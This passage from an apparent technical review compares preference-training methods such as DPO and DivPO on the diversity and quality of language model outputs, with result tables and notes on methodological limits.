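When prompted to generate descriptions of people with a name, a birthplace and an occupation, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named more than 10% of them Astrid. Lanchantin and colleagues generated 10,000 descriptions from this model and from each of the versions trained with DPO and DivPO, then divided the number of distinct values by the number of valid outputs. The result averaged 24% for the original model, 9% after DPO and 54% after DivPO, with both methods using freshly sampled answers for training. The average reward was about the same for all three models.

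In another test, models had to give five words that could appear in a story with a given title. The table shows the number of different words in 16 answers, out of a possible 80, and the win rate against the original model when DivPO used the model's own probabilities to select pairs.

| Training | Different words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | – |
| DPO | 31.1 | 83.5% |
| DivPO, ρ = 10 | 34.3 | 84.1% |
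| DivPO, ρ = 20 | 44.4 | 75.9% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30 | 54.3 | 67.7% |
| DivPO, ρ = 40 | 64.6 | 53.7% |
| DivPO, ρ = 50 | 72.1 | 39.7% |

A small increase in variety over DPO did not lower the win rate, but larger increases lowered it steadily. At ρ = 30, the model still beat its starting point on both variety and win rate. Answer length can't explain the pattern, because Lanchantin and colleagues counted only the first five words of each answer.

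The decline still doesn't prove that variety itself lowers win rate, because ρ also changes how much a model can learn about quality from each pair. If rewards for a prompt range from 0.10 to 0.20, the two answers in a pair differ by at least 0.08 at ρ = 10, but may have almost equal rewards at ρ = 50. Picking answers at random from the same two groups would separate the effects. Using the same reward model to score the training candidates and determine the win rates may also inflate the results for all the trained models.

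Results may also depend on how others implement the method. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) takes the top and bottom quarters of the answers instead of a share of the score range, and uses entropy to measure how unusual each one is. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) has a similar aim for multi-step agents, and keeps several successful courses of action in the training data.

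### Measured effects

None of these methods has been measured for its effects on likelihood, diversity and quality together, so there is no test of the full proposed chain, in which lower likelihood increases variety and greater variety changes the win rate. The table entries for DPOP and N-DPO refer to the comparison on UltraFeedback.

| Method | What it acts on | Likelihood of preferred completions | Diversity | Quality |
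|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPOP | Falls in the preferred completion's likelihood | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | No gain over the starting model on AlpacaEval 2 |
| SquaredPO | The divergence in the penalty | Fell less than under DPO | Unmeasured | Held at 51% against the starting model, while DPO fell to 35% |
| N-DPO | The pair's total likelihood | Roughly constant in Llama | Unmeasured | Above DPO on AlpacaEval 2 for all three models |
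| SPL | The weight on entropy | Unmeasured | Higher than DPO (embedding distance, judge's ratings) | Fell as variety rose; more hard problems solved in 128 attempts at some settings |
| QEMPO | Entropy, with no reference model | Unmeasured | Higher than RLHF (lexical, semantic and syntactic average) | Equal or slightly higher on MT-Bench |
| DivPO | The choice of training pairs | Unmeasured | Higher than DPO from ρ = 10 (different words) | Win rate level with DPO at ρ = 10, then falling |
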